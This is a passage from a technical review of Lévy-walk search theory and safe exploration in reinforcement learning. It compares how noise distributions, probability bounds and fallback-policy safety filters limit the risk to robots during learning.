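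The Lévy foraging hypothesis holds that natural selection has therefore led animals to move in Lévy walks. The best-known evidence came from albatrosses with sensors on their feet that recorded when the birds were dry and so presumably flying. Klages recounts that a later analysis found some of the longest "flights" were periods when the birds were sitting on an island. The power law disappeared once the researchers removed these periods, though a further study concluded that some individual albatrosses do follow one. Campeau et al. (2022) simulated the evolution of move lengths and found that selection often produced Lévy-like movement, but only under some conditions. Small populations, long searches and searching that used little energy favoured it over Brownian movement.

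### Does the optimum hold in two dimensions?

The argument for μ = 2 holds on a line, because a walker that leaves one target is always between two of them. In a plane, the walker can miss the old target and wander off. *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2* (Levernier, Textor and colleagues, 2020) showed that in two or more dimensions, the rate of finding targets is proportional to their density for every μ. If targets become ten times rarer, every Lévy walk takes about ten times as long to find one, so choosing μ well helps only to a limited extent, even when targets are extremely sparse. The best value also depends on the vision distance, the typical length of short moves and how far from the last target the walker starts again.

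Buldyrev, Raposo and colleagues (2021), who include Viswanathan, replied in *Comment on “Inverse Square Lévy Walks are not Optimal Search Strategies for d ≥ 2”*. They accepted that the rate is proportional to density and that different values of μ can be best in different settings. They rejected the claim of a limited gain. Let δ be the distance between the walker's starting point and the edge of the last target's detection circle, divided by the circle's radius. If δ and the scale of the shortest moves both become very small, they argue, efficiency grows as

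δ^(−(μ−1)/2) for μ below 2

δ^(−(3−μ)/2) for μ above 2

A search with μ = 2 is about ten times as efficient as straight lines or Brownian motion when δ = 0.01, and about 1,000 times as efficient when δ = 0.000001. Simulations in the plane also showed efficiency peaking at μ = 2 when δ was small.

This advantage comes from finding the same target again. A walker that could start inside the detection circle would do even better, because it would find the target again at once. Buldyrev and colleagues agree that straight lines are best when the walker starts farther away and targets are sparse. In two or more dimensions, the case for μ = 2 in this model therefore depends on the walker starting almost at the edge of a target it can revisit.

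### Targets of unknown size

*Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes* (Guinard and Korman, 2020) proves that μ = 2 works well in two dimensions, using a different model. A single target sits in a square of area n whose opposite edges join, so a walker leaving on one side comes back on the other. The walker starts at a random point and can detect the target only when it stops within distance 1 of it. Moves are at most half the width of the square.

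Let D be the target's diameter, the greatest distance between two of its points. Even a searcher with unlimited memory that can see while moving needs a time of order n/D on average. Guinard and Korman prove that the walk with μ = 2 needs at most of order (n log³n)/D, so it's close to the best possible for every target size. For other exponents, they prove these lower limits on the ratio to the best possible time, up to constant factors:

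- n^((2−μ)/2)/D if μ is below 2, which is large for small targets because the walker rarely stops near them
- D^(μ−2) if μ is between 2 and 3, which is large for big targets because the walker takes too long to reach distant regions

A walk with another exponent can do as well, but only if it is tuned to the target's size. The proof also shows that the target's shape matters little. In simulations, a line took only about twice as long to find as a disc of the same diameter. If the target were a hazard, a cable lying across the floor would be nearly as easy to run into as a round hole as wide as the cable is long.

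These results disagree mostly because the models differ in where the walker starts and how it detects targets. Guinard and Korman's walker doesn't start beside a target, so it gains nothing from revisits, and μ = 2 helps it because it can move past a target without detecting it. When they let the walker detect targets while moving, values of μ near 1 worked best in their simulations.

### How the search ends

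Zhao and colleagues changed how the search ends. Their walker explores a finite square with 5,000 targets and can revisit them, but only new ones count towards its efficiency. If the search ends after a fixed distance, straight lines are always best. If it ends after a fixed number of moves, the best μ rises from about 1 for very short searches to 3 for very long ones, because a walker with long moves soon finds most of the targets and then travels far to find few new ones.

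| Setting | How the walker detects targets | Best μ |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed targets, 1999 model | While moving | Near 1 |
| Revisitable targets on a line | While moving | 2 |
| Revisitable targets in a plane, start almost touching the last one | While moving | 2 |
| The same, start farther away and sparse targets | While moving | Near 1 |
| One target of unknown size in a finite area | Only when stopped | 2 |
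| New targets in a finite area, fixed distance | While moving | Near 1 |
| The same, fixed number of moves | While moving | 1 to 3 |

Efficiency, the number of targets found per metre, can be misleading if the targets are dangerous, because the chance of a catastrophe in a run depends on the total number found. For any fixed number of moves, Zhao and colleagues' walker finds more different targets when μ is smaller, even in long searches, where μ = 3 is the most efficient. If each target could destroy a robot, the most efficient walk in a long search would be one of the safest, because it covers the least ground.

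### Efficient and reliable strategies

*Efficiency functionals for the Lévy flight foraging hypothesis* (Dipierro, Giacomin and Valdinoci, 2022) describes a trade-off between an "optimal (but somehow unreliable)" Lévy strategy and a "more secure" Brownian one. It models a forager that diffuses along a line, and defines efficiency as the forager's encounters with food over a time T divided by a penalty, such as T or the average distance from home.

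In one example, the food is at the starting point and the cost is T. The efficiency is then

Γ(1/(μ − 1)) / [π T^(1/(μ−1)) (μ − 2)]

where μ lies between 2 and 3 and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As μ approaches 2, the efficiency grows without limit, but for a long search the worst value of μ is only slightly higher. With T = 100,000, μ = 2.001 gives 1.8 times the efficiency of Brownian motion, while μ = 2.1 gives about 5% of it. A small error in the exponent thus turns an excellent strategy into a very poor one. Dipierro and colleagues point out that this depends on treating the food as a single point and on a forager without memory.

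"Secure" here means reliable at finding food, not safe from harm. If the food were instead a heat source that gradually damaged the walker, the same formula would measure the walker's average exposure, and the efficient strategy would be harmful. The formula would be less informative about a catastrophe, which depends on the first encounter.

### Foraging under risk

Some foraging models include danger. In *Lévy Walks Suboptimal under Predation Risk*, Abe and Shimada (2015) added predators to a search for food and found that the best strategy often changed from a Lévy walk to a Brownian one, depending on the speed and density of the predators. The walks that encountered more food also exposed the forager to more predation.

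Reynolds (2010) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Balancing the competing demands of harvesting and safety from predation*, where Lévy walks did better than a composite Brownian walk only under a risk of predation. In a composite walk, the forager switches to a more intensive search after finding prey. According to *Survival in patchy landscapes*, well-timed switching gives the composite walk the advantage when predation is rare, and the Lévy walk does better only when the risk is considerable. But the two models compare Lévy walks with different alternatives, and neither shows that heavy tails are safe or dangerous in general.

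Predators may also notice some kinds of movement more than others. In *Virtual prey with Lévy motion are preferentially attacked by predatory fish*, Ioannou, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) showed simulated prey to three-spined sticklebacks, which targeted prey with Lévy motion twice as often as prey with Brownian motion. A person or another vehicle might similarly react to how a robot moves, unlike a wall.

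In other models, the forager can die wherever it goes. *Lévy flight movements prevent extinctions and maximize population abundances* (2018) uses a predator-prey model and finds that high predator mortality favours Brownian movement, which keeps predators near the patch of prey where they were born. *Optimal search strategies of space-time coupled random walkers with finite lifetimes* (2015) studies walkers with exponentially distributed move lengths and a limited lifetime. Mortality matters most when the lifetime is about as long as the search, because a much shorter-lived walker hardly ever finds the target and a much longer-lived one usually finds it before dying. For a robot, this kind of death is more like a random component failure than a collision, because it doesn't depend on the route taken.

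### The same walk finds rewards and hazards

Abe and Shimada's result suggests a general rule. Suppose that rewards and hazards lie scattered in the same way, that the walker detects both at the same distance, and that each object is a hazard with probability q, independently of the others. Until the walker reaches an object, its path doesn't depend on which kind it is. Each new object is therefore a hazard with probability q for every value of μ, and the probability that the first m different objects are all harmless is

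(1 − q)^m

If each new object has a probability q = 1% of being harmful, the chance that the first 50 are all harmless is 61% for both a Lévy walk and a Brownian walk. If a better exponent lets the walker find 200 objects in the same time, the chance that all of them are harmless falls to 13%. A faster search therefore raises the risk per hour, although the risk per new object stays the same.

A walker that returns to the same few places can collect many rewards while meeting few hazards, because revisiting a reward that has already proved harmless doesn't increase m. This applies to the case in which Buldyrev and colleagues defend μ = 2, because most of the advantage of μ = 2 there comes from finding the last target again.

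The rule is inferred from the models, not measured. It fails when hazards and rewards differ in location or in how the walker encounters them.

### Hazards at the edge

Suppose a robot starts at the centre of a round room with a radius of 100 units, where rewards are scattered over the floor and the only hazard is the wall. If it moves in a straight line, it hits the wall after 100 units. If it turns in a random direction after every unit, it travels about 10,000 units on average before hitting the wall. If the robot detects rewards within one unit of its path, it searches about 200 square units of floor before the collision on the straight path and roughly 4,000 on the winding one. The winding path therefore searches about 20 times as much of the room before a collision, though it covers new ground more slowly.

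The situation is different for a robot that starts right beside a wall. *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries* (Caramês, Matos and colleagues, 2026) sets out to defend the 1999 result with a simplified model. The walker starts just outside a small circle, which represents the last target, and inside a large one, which represents all the others. The search ends when it reaches either circle. The paper finds that μ = 2 makes the average search shortest as the starting point approaches the inner circle, provided that the shortest moves are even smaller than the distance to that circle and the outer circle is very far away. At such a short distance, the inner circle looks like a flat wall, so the result is the same in three dimensions.

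If both circles are walls that damage the robot, this optimum becomes the worst choice, because μ = 2 gives the shortest average time to a collision. That average depends heavily on the few walks that get away from the near wall. If the robot instead starts right against a single flat wall, a theorem by Erik Sparre Andersen shows that μ doesn't affect the number of moves before a collision. It affects only how long those moves take. The probability of avoiding the wall for n moves is about 1/√(πn), or 5.6% for 100 moves.

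### Hazards seen in advance

A walker that can see a hazard before reaching it can turn away. Klages describes a laboratory experiment by Thomas Ings and Lars Chittka with 30 bumblebees, which fed one at a time from a wall of 16 artificial flowers. The researchers put model spiders on a quarter of the flowers, along with traps that briefly held any bee that landed there. They then switched off the traps but left the models in place, and compared the bees' flights with those recorded before the spiders were added.

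The spiders changed how the bees' velocity along the wall was correlated over time, but not the distribution of their velocities. Without spiders, the correlation stayed positive for a relatively long time because the bees flew more or less directly from flower to flower. When spiders were present, it soon became negative because the bees often turned back from dangerous flowers. A simple model reproduced this change by adding a force that pushed the bee away from the spiders.

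The bees thus responded to danger by changing the temporal correlation of their movement, not its marginal distribution. Exploration noise generated in advance can't change in response to danger, so a robot using it turns away from a hazard only once its policy has learned to recognise it.

### Hazards met only when the walker stops

Some hazards are dangerous only where a move ends, such as a weak roof under a drone that lands on it. Guinard and Korman's model applies to such hazards if the hazard replaces the target. Because their walker starts at a random point in a space without edges, each stop is equally likely to be anywhere. The expected number of stops on a hazard is therefore the number of stops times the fraction of the area the hazard covers. The table gives this number for a drone that flies 10,000 units in moves of 1 to 150 units, with unsafe surfaces covering 0.1% of the area.

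| μ | Average move | Number of stops | Expected stops on an unsafe surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 30 | 340 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5,000 | 5 |

If the drone can spot rewards while flying, long moves are better for both reward and safety, since they cover new ground quickly with few landings. Short moves are better if the drone collects samples only where it lands and the hazards are overhead cables that it can hit in flight. Each landing requires an average of 30 units of exposed flight with μ near 1, but only 2 with μ = 3.

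A walk with μ = 2 efficiently finds objects of every size, including hazards. If the rewards are small and the hazards large, a higher μ makes the hazards harder to find. For a hazard 100 units across, Guinard and Korman's lower bound on the search time with μ = 2.5 is about ten times the best possible search time, up to a constant factor. A designer who knows how big the hazards are can use this to choose μ.

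## Bounds that limit the size of the noise at each step

If a designer knows roughly how actions move the arm and where its safe region ends, the algorithm can shrink the noise whenever the arm gets close to the edge. *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for doing this and proves that it keeps the system inside its safe region at every time step with probability at least η. A requirement that a safety condition hold with at least a stated probability is called a chance constraint.

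### How the rule sets the noise

The safe region consists of all states x that satisfy a list of limits hⱼᵀx ≤ dⱼ. The vector hⱼ picks out the quantity that limit j restricts, such as a speed, and dⱼ is its highest permitted value. At each step, the controller works as follows:

1. It predicts the next state without noise, x̂ = Ax + Bμ(x) + w̄. The matrices A and B form a linear model of the system, μ(x) is the policy's action and w̄ is the average outside disturbance.
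2. It computes the margin to each limit, mⱼ = dⱼ − hⱼᵀx̂ − δⱼ, where δⱼ is the largest error the linear model can make in that quantity.
3. It adds Gaussian noise that is small enough for the margins. If all components of the action have the same noise scale σ, the condition for every limit is √(σ²‖hⱼᵀB‖² + sⱼ²) ≤ mⱼ/Φ⁻¹(η′).
4. If the disturbance alone is too large for a margin, it takes an action without noise that will very probably keep the system inside.
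5. If the system is already outside, it takes a series of actions without noise that bring it back within τ steps with probability at least ξ.

The left side of the condition in step 3 is the standard deviation of the combined push from the noise and the disturbance, and sⱼ is the disturbance's share. Φ⁻¹(η′) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian draw stays below with probability η′. For n limits and time step k,

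η′ = 1 − [1 − (η/ξᵏ)^(1/τ)]/n

This is stricter than η because the system could cross any of the n limits, stay outside for up to τ steps, or fail to return.

In one of the paper's simulations, the action is the torque on a pendulum whose speed must stay below 6 radians per second. One unit of torque changes the speed by 0.15 per step. The disturbance adds 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the linear model can be wrong by up to 0.735 because it leaves out gravity. With η = 0.95, ξ = 0.9998 and τ = 2, Φ⁻¹(η′) is 2.24 at the start of an episode. If the policy's own torque is zero, the rule allows σ = 14 at rest, σ = 2.2 at 4 radians per second, and no noise above about 4.5 radians per second.

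### The theorem and its assumptions

Okawa and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies the chance constraint at every step under four assumptions:

- The designer knows A and B.
- The disturbance is Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, and is uncorrelated with the exploration noise.
- The designer knows an upper limit on the model's error that holds for every state and action.
- The action affects every restricted quantity within one step, so that hⱼᵀB is never zero.

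The last assumption rules out the common case of a position limit on a torque-controlled joint, because a torque changes the joint's speed in the next step but its position only in the step after that. The limits in both of the paper's simulations were on speed. In this form, the rule could stop a torque-controlled arm from moving too fast but could not keep it away from a wall. It could keep an arm like the simulated Fetch away from a wall, because that arm's actions set the gripper's displacement.

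The motors must also be strong enough to produce the noise-free actions. For the pendulum, the noise-free action cancels the predicted speed. At 5 radians per second, this takes more than 30 newton metres of torque, over six times what is needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

### Simulations

Okawa and colleagues combined the rule with DDPG and tested it on the pendulum and on a robot arm with two joints. Each test had 10 runs of 100 episodes, with 100 steps per episode. In both tests, the agent was inside the limits in at least 95% of episodes at every step, and its costs fell as it learned. With an earlier version of the rule, which ignores disturbances, the agent also learned, but the share of episodes inside the limits fell below 95% at some steps.

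Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane (2021), in *Automatic Exploration Process Adjustment for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested that version without disturbances on a small nonlinear system, using 15,000 episodes of 15 steps. With constant noise of σ = 1, the agent stayed above 95% but learned slowly. With σ = 10, it learned quickly but fell below 95% at some steps. With the rule, it learned quickly and stayed above 95%.

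Near the target, the rule allowed σ to be about 4.3. The experiment did not include constant noise of about that size, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adjusting the noise at every step and how much from choosing a better average size.

### How the tail changes the bound

With a single limit and no disturbance or model error, the bound is

σ ≤ m/Φ⁻¹(q)

where m is the margin and q is the required probability. If the gripper's predicted position is 0.3 cm from the wall and q is 99.9%, then Φ⁻¹(q) is 3.09 and σ can be at most 0.097 cm.

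This holds only for Gaussian noise. Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.097 cm would carry the gripper into the wall in about 10% of such steps instead of 0.1%. For any other known distribution, the designer has to replace Φ⁻¹(q) with the q-quantile of that distribution at unit scale.

If the designer knows only that the noise has mean 0 and variance σ², Cantelli's inequality gives

P(noise ≥ m) ≤ σ²/(σ² + m²)

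Setting the right side to 1 − q gives σ ≤ m√((1 − q)/q), or 0.0095 cm in the example, about a tenth of the Gaussian bound. *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses the same factor to tighten constraints and notes that it is more conservative than the Gaussian one. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. Noise that moves the gripper back by 0.0003 cm in 999 steps out of 1,000 and forward by 0.3 cm in the other one has exactly the permitted variance, so the bound has to allow for it.

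The bound is slightly tighter if the distribution is known to have a single peak. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* (2023) uses the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which multiplies Cantelli's probability by 4/9 at high thresholds. The table gives the largest noise scale in centimetres for a margin of 0.3 cm.

| Noise | 99.9% safe per step | 99.999999% safe per step |
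|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.097 | 0.053 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.051 | 0.0011 |
| Any with a single peak and known variance | 0.014 | 0.000045 |
| Any with known variance | 0.0095 | 0.00003 |
| Cauchy | 0.00094 | 0.0000000094 |

The scale is the standard deviation except for the Cauchy, which has none. Cantelli's inequality doesn't cover Cauchy noise for the same reason.

A designer rarely needs these general bounds for exploration noise, because a computer draws it from a known distribution. They are more useful for outside disturbances. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, consider a controller that estimates the size of the disturbance while it operates. Even for a Gaussian disturbance, the controller needs a larger margin if it doesn't know the variance. In one dimension and at the 99.9% level, the tighter of their two bounds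 requires a margin of 8.3 estimated standard deviations after 10 measurements and 6.8 after a very large number. If the controller knew the variance, 3.09 standard deviations would be enough. When no action leaves enough margin, the controller has to accept a higher risk or go without a guarantee.

### Correcting the bound for correlated noise

The Gaussian bound assumes independent draws. Under autoregressive noise with φ = 0.9, after a draw of 2.5, the next draw has about a 2.7% chance of exceeding 3.09, 27 times the intended risk.

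The corrected bound uses the distribution of the next draw given all the earlier ones. If that distribution has mean M and standard deviation s, the bound is

σ ≤ m/(M + sΦ⁻¹(q))

For autoregressive noise, M is φ times the previous draw and s is √(1 − φ²). Positive draws push towards the wall. If the denominator is zero or negative, the noise pushes away from the wall strongly enough that this limit sets no bound. The table again uses a margin of 0.3 cm, a required probability of 99.9% and φ = 0.9.

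| Previous draw | Risk with the uncorrected σ of 0.097 cm | Largest σ with the corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 1 in a trillion | 0.22 cm |
| 1 | 1 in 4 million | 0.13 cm |
| 2.5 | 2.7% | 0.083 cm |
| 3 | 19% | 0.074 cm |

After a draw near zero, the corrected bound allows more than twice as much noise as the uncorrected one, because the next draw can't be far from zero. For pink noise in blocks of 10,000 values, M depends on every earlier value in the block, and s is about 0.56.

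Large draws and small margins tend to occur together, since a gripper near the wall is often there because the noise has been pushing it that way. Suppose the noise has φ = 0.9 and a constant scale, and the gripper's controller removes a tenth of its deviation from the target at each step. When the gripper's position is two standard deviations from the target, the next draw has about a 0.9% chance of exceeding 3.09 noise standard deviations in the same direction. At three standard deviations from the target, the chance is about 7%.

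The effect of leaving the bound uncorrected depends on how the algorithm rescales the noise. If it multiplies the whole draw by the new σ at every step, the gripper hits the wall only when the draw exceeds 3.09, which still happens in 0.1% of steps on average. The guarantee therefore holds over the run as a whole but fails at particular moments. However, Okawa and colleagues' proof no longer applies, because it assumes that the risk after a return to the safe region doesn't depend on how the system left. If the gripper took two steps to return, the next draw would exceed 3.09 again about one time in four.

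If the algorithm instead rescales only the fresh part of the noise, the average risk rises too. Suppose the gripper is 0.6 cm from the wall, the policy does nothing, and a draw of 2 moves the gripper 0.39 cm closer. That leaves 0.21 cm, but nine tenths of the push, or 0.35 cm, carries over to the next step, so the gripper almost certainly hits the wall, however small the fresh noise is. To prevent this, the algorithm has to subtract the carried-over push from the margin before it sets the fresh noise, and discard that push if it is larger than the margin.

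In *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise*, Leon and Kara (2026) study correlated noise that the controller cannot observe directly. They show that the controller needs both the system's current state and the distribution of the noise given the history. If the influence of past values is weak enough and fades exponentially, a memory of the last N steps gives an error that shrinks roughly as √N ρ^√N, where ρ is below 1. Pink noise doesn't meet this condition because the influence of its past values fades too slowly. Exploration noise is easier to handle because the algorithm generated the earlier draws and can store them. It could also inspect the next draw and replace it if it is dangerous, similar to methods that override the learner's action.

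A designer can also require the probability to hold only when calculated from the start of the run, which allows a higher risk at some moments. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) does this for linear systems with correlated disturbances. Its method calculates in advance how far the disturbances can move the system from its planned path, and keeps the path at least that far from the limits. With the 10% controller and Gaussian noise of 0.1 cm per step, a 99.9% guarantee requires the planned path to stay 0.7 cm from the wall under white noise and 2.2 cm under noise with φ = 0.9. Hewing and colleagues warn that enforcing the probability again from each state the system reaches can make the controller overly cautious or leave it with no permitted action.

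### From one step to a whole run

If each step is safe with probability at least q, regardless of what happened before, then all N steps of a run are safe with probability at least q^N. For q = 99.9% and N = 1,000, this bound is only 37%.

Okawa and colleagues' 95% guarantee allows the system to be outside its limits in one step out of 20. In their proof, the probability that a pendulum inside its limits stays inside at the next step is at least 97.5% at the start of an episode and at least 98.4% by the end. Multiplying these probabilities over the 100 steps of an episode guarantees only a 13% chance that the pendulum never exceeds its speed limit, though the actual chance may be much higher.

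When the steps depend on each other in an unknown way, the designer can still bound the risk of the whole run by adding up the risks of the steps. If each of T steps fails with probability at most δ, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee of this form for noise added to the policy's parameters instead of its actions. Its method limits the perturbation so that it uses up at most half of a guaranteed minimum margin. With δ = 1 in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99% for 10,000 iterations but falls to zero for a million.

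To keep the total risk of a million-step run below 1%, a designer can limit the risk at each step to 1 in 100 million, which is the last column of the table of noise scales. For Gaussian noise with a margin of 0.3 cm, this lowers the largest allowed σ from 0.097 to 0.053 cm. White noise takes time proportional to 1/σ² to carry a gripper a given distance, so exploration near the wall becomes about 3.3 times slower. The slowdown is about 2,200 times for Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom and about 100,000 times under Cantelli's bound. Such a guarantee is therefore practical with Gaussian noise but hardly practical with heavy-tailed noise.

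Recovery must also be more reliable in longer runs. Okawa and colleagues' theorem requires ξ to be above η^(1/T), where T is the number of steps before a restart. With η = 0.95 and 100 steps, the system must return to its safe region in at least 99.95% of attempts. With a million steps and no restart, it can fail at most about once in 20 million attempts. If leaving the region even once destroys the arm, recovery can't help, and the designer has to set the noise based on the probability of never leaving.

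## Bounds that rely on a fallback policy or a learned safety estimate

A designer can also leave the noise as it is and add a safety filter that checks every action before the robot executes it. The agent may propose any action, and the filter either passes it on or replaces it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual parts of a filter: a fallback policy, a measure of how safe a state or action is, and a rule for switching between the agent and the fallback. Most filters switch completely to the fallback once measured safety falls below a threshold.

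Some theorems about such methods bound the probability that anything unsafe happens in the whole run, while others bound the expected cost or the probability of failure in one episode. A robot arm with a 1% chance of breaking in each episode satisfies a bound of 0.01 expected breakages per episode, but about ten arms would break over 1,000 episodes.

### Safe sets that grow during exploration

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove a bound for the whole run. In their example, a rover on Mars moves between the cells of a grid. It knows which cell each move leads to but not how steep the cells are. Each cell s has a safety value g(s), which must be at least h. The designer knows a few safe starting cells and a constant L, the most that g can change per unit of distance. The rover then repeats these steps:

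1. It estimates g in each cell by averaging noisy measurements from nearby, and computes a lower confidence limit l(s).
2. It certifies a new cell s if l(s′) − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h for some cell s′ that it has already certified.
3. It discards any new cell that it could not reach from the certified cells or could not return from.
4. It drives through certified cells to the most uncertain place from which the set might still grow, and measures there.

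The proof is by induction. The starting cells are safe by assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence interval contains the true value at all times. When this holds, g(s′) is at least l(s′), and g(s) is lower than g(s′) by at most L times the distance between s and s′. Each newly certified cell therefore has a g of at least h, and the rover enters only the starting cells and certified ones. The probability of ever entering an unsafe cell is at most δ, however long the run, because all the steps depend on the same event.

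In the Mars simulation, g is minus the tangent of the slope, and slopes above 29° are unsafe. With the paper's settings, a cell with an estimated slope of 20° has a margin of 0.19. To certify a neighbouring cell, the rover needs 0.08 of margin left after subtracting the uncertainty. Ten measurements give an uncertainty of 0.146, which leaves only 0.045. A hundred measurements reduce the uncertainty to 0.101, which leaves 0.089, enough to certify the neighbour.

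Murali and colleagues tested the method on real terrain data in which a sixth of the cells were unsafe. The rover never entered an unsafe cell. It did so once with an older method based on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict an unknown function and the uncertainty of each prediction.

The only noise in this theorem is measurement error. The rover chooses each destination by its uncertainty, adds no random noise to its actions and always reaches the one it chooses. If random noise could push it into a neighbouring cell, the proof would also require that cell to be certified.

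A moving arm needs a stricter test than a rover that can stop anywhere, because the arm can be in a harmless position but moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, therefore certify pairs of states and actions. In their feasible zone, every state is within the limits, and every possible next state, however unlikely, has at least one action that keeps the system in the zone. They study systems without random disturbances and report no violations in classic control tasks. With Gaussian disturbances, their definition would usually leave no pairs to certify, because a Gaussian draw can be any size.

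### A cost budget with a fallback policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, allow random disturbances and limit the expected cost instead. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly, which the designer can train in a simulator or from recorded data. At each step t, the algorithm adds up

c + γᵗQ(s, a)

where c is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later costs count for less. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action a and then following the fallback policy. It includes a penalty for uncertainty about how the system will respond. If the sum is below the budget d, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over until the end of the episode.

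Suppose an arm has a cost budget of 5 and has already used 3. If a familiar movement followed by the fallback has an estimated cost of 1.5, the total would be 4.5, so the arm may make the movement. If an unfamiliar movement has an estimated cost of 2.5 because the model is uncertain about it, the total would be 5.5, so the fallback takes over.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof relies on the fact that before each action, the algorithm has checked that it could still afford to hand over control afterwards. It makes four main assumptions:

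- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, at rates with known limits.
- The dynamics are regular enough to learn from limited data, in a precise mathematical sense.
- The fallback policy meets the budget under every model of the system that is consistent with the designer's prior knowledge.
- The disturbances are Gaussian and independent from step to step. Wendl and colleagues note that the proof could be extended to sub-Gaussian disturbances, whose tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian.

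The last assumption concerns environment noise, such as a gust of wind or a slipping wheel. It acts after the robot has chosen its action, so no filter can check it beforehand. Exploration noise is part of the proposed action, which SOOPER checks after drawing it, so the safety theorem holds even if the proposals are heavy-tailed or correlated. SOOPER explores mostly by rewarding the agent for visiting states where its model is uncertain, rather than through random noise.

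The scale of the environment noise also determines the penalty for model uncertainty. In the theorem, the penalty is the model's uncertainty about the next state multiplied by

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n)β/σ

where C reflects the largest possible cost, n is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the confidence intervals and σ is the standard deviation of the disturbances. For C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 5,900, so an uncertainty of only 0.001 adds about 6 to the estimated cost. The penalty is larger when σ is small, because random disturbances then do less to blur the difference between the model and the real system.

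A limit on discounted cost gives little protection against a late catastrophe. If breaking the arm has a one-off cost of 1 and γ is 0.99, breaking it at step 459 adds only 0.0099 to the discounted cost. A budget of 0.01 would therefore allow a policy that was certain to break the arm at that step.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, the car stayed within the cost limit throughout and eventually earned about twice the reward of the fallback policy.

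In simulation, the agent also met its cost limits when random errors of up to 0.25 were added to every action, on a scale from −1 to 1. The errors were added after the check, as exploration noise would be if a designer put it in the wrong place. They were independent and bounded, so the test did not cover heavy-tailed or correlated errors.

### Safety under many sampled models

SOOPER protects against model errors by adding a penalty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws many possible models of the system from a Gaussian process and adjusts each one as data come in to keep it within the current confidence limits. A policy may control the robot only if its expected cost is below the budget by a set margin in every sampled model.

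They prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every episode. The total is undiscounted, so late harm counts in full. The proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the real system everywhere, which can take very many samples. If each state variable of a sampled model independently has an 8% chance of being close enough, a system with one state variable needs 36 models for a 95% chance of at least one good model, and a system with four needs about 73,000. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

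On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, their method met its cost limits throughout training in five runs per task. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limits in both tasks. They also trained a race car three times, using several neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit, while the version with the average model had higher costs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle, so the car could have some collisions and still meet the limit.

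The policies in this theorem are deterministic, so they contain no exploration noise. The algorithm makes them explore by requiring each episode to yield enough information about the system.

The theorem again assumes independent Gaussian disturbances. Vignola and colleagues say that stronger smoothness assumptions would allow sub-Gaussian disturbances, but that the amount of data needed could grow exponentially with episode length. For instance, if the system could enlarge a small difference by 10% at each step, that difference could grow about 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

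### Earlier methods with learned critics and experts

These methods need a policy or a set of states that is safe from the start, but the method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) needs only a signal when the agent fails. It trains a neural network, called a safety critic, to overestimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. If the estimate for a proposed action is above a threshold, the agent draws another, up to 100 times. If every estimate is above the threshold, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate.

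They prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2k)·γA/(1 − γ)²

where χ is the permitted probability, ζ is the sampling error and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The last term allows for the change in the policy: k limits the size of the update, and A is the most that the new policy's next action can change the expected number of failures in any state. With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, this term is about 1,400A. If A is only 0.001, the term is 1.4, which is useless as a limit on a probability unless the critic's overestimate cancels it. That would take an average overestimate of about 0.014.

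In simulation, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. However, Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge "quite a few failures" even with χ set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. At least a few failures are unavoidable when an agent learns about danger only by failing.

Resampling also works less well with correlated noise. Suppose a gripper is near a wall and only noise draws below 1 are safe. An independent Gaussian draw is safe 84% of the time, so the agent soon finds a safe action. With autoregressive noise at φ = 0.9 and a previous draw of 3, the next draw stays close to 2.7, and 100 attempts have only about a 0.5% chance of producing a safe draw. To avoid this, the algorithm has to discard both the carried-over and the new parts of the noise.

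Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used an expert driving policy as the fallback. The car executes the agent's action if the expert policy's probability density for that action is at least η. Otherwise, the expert drives. If the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε at every step, the expected discounted number of failures is at most

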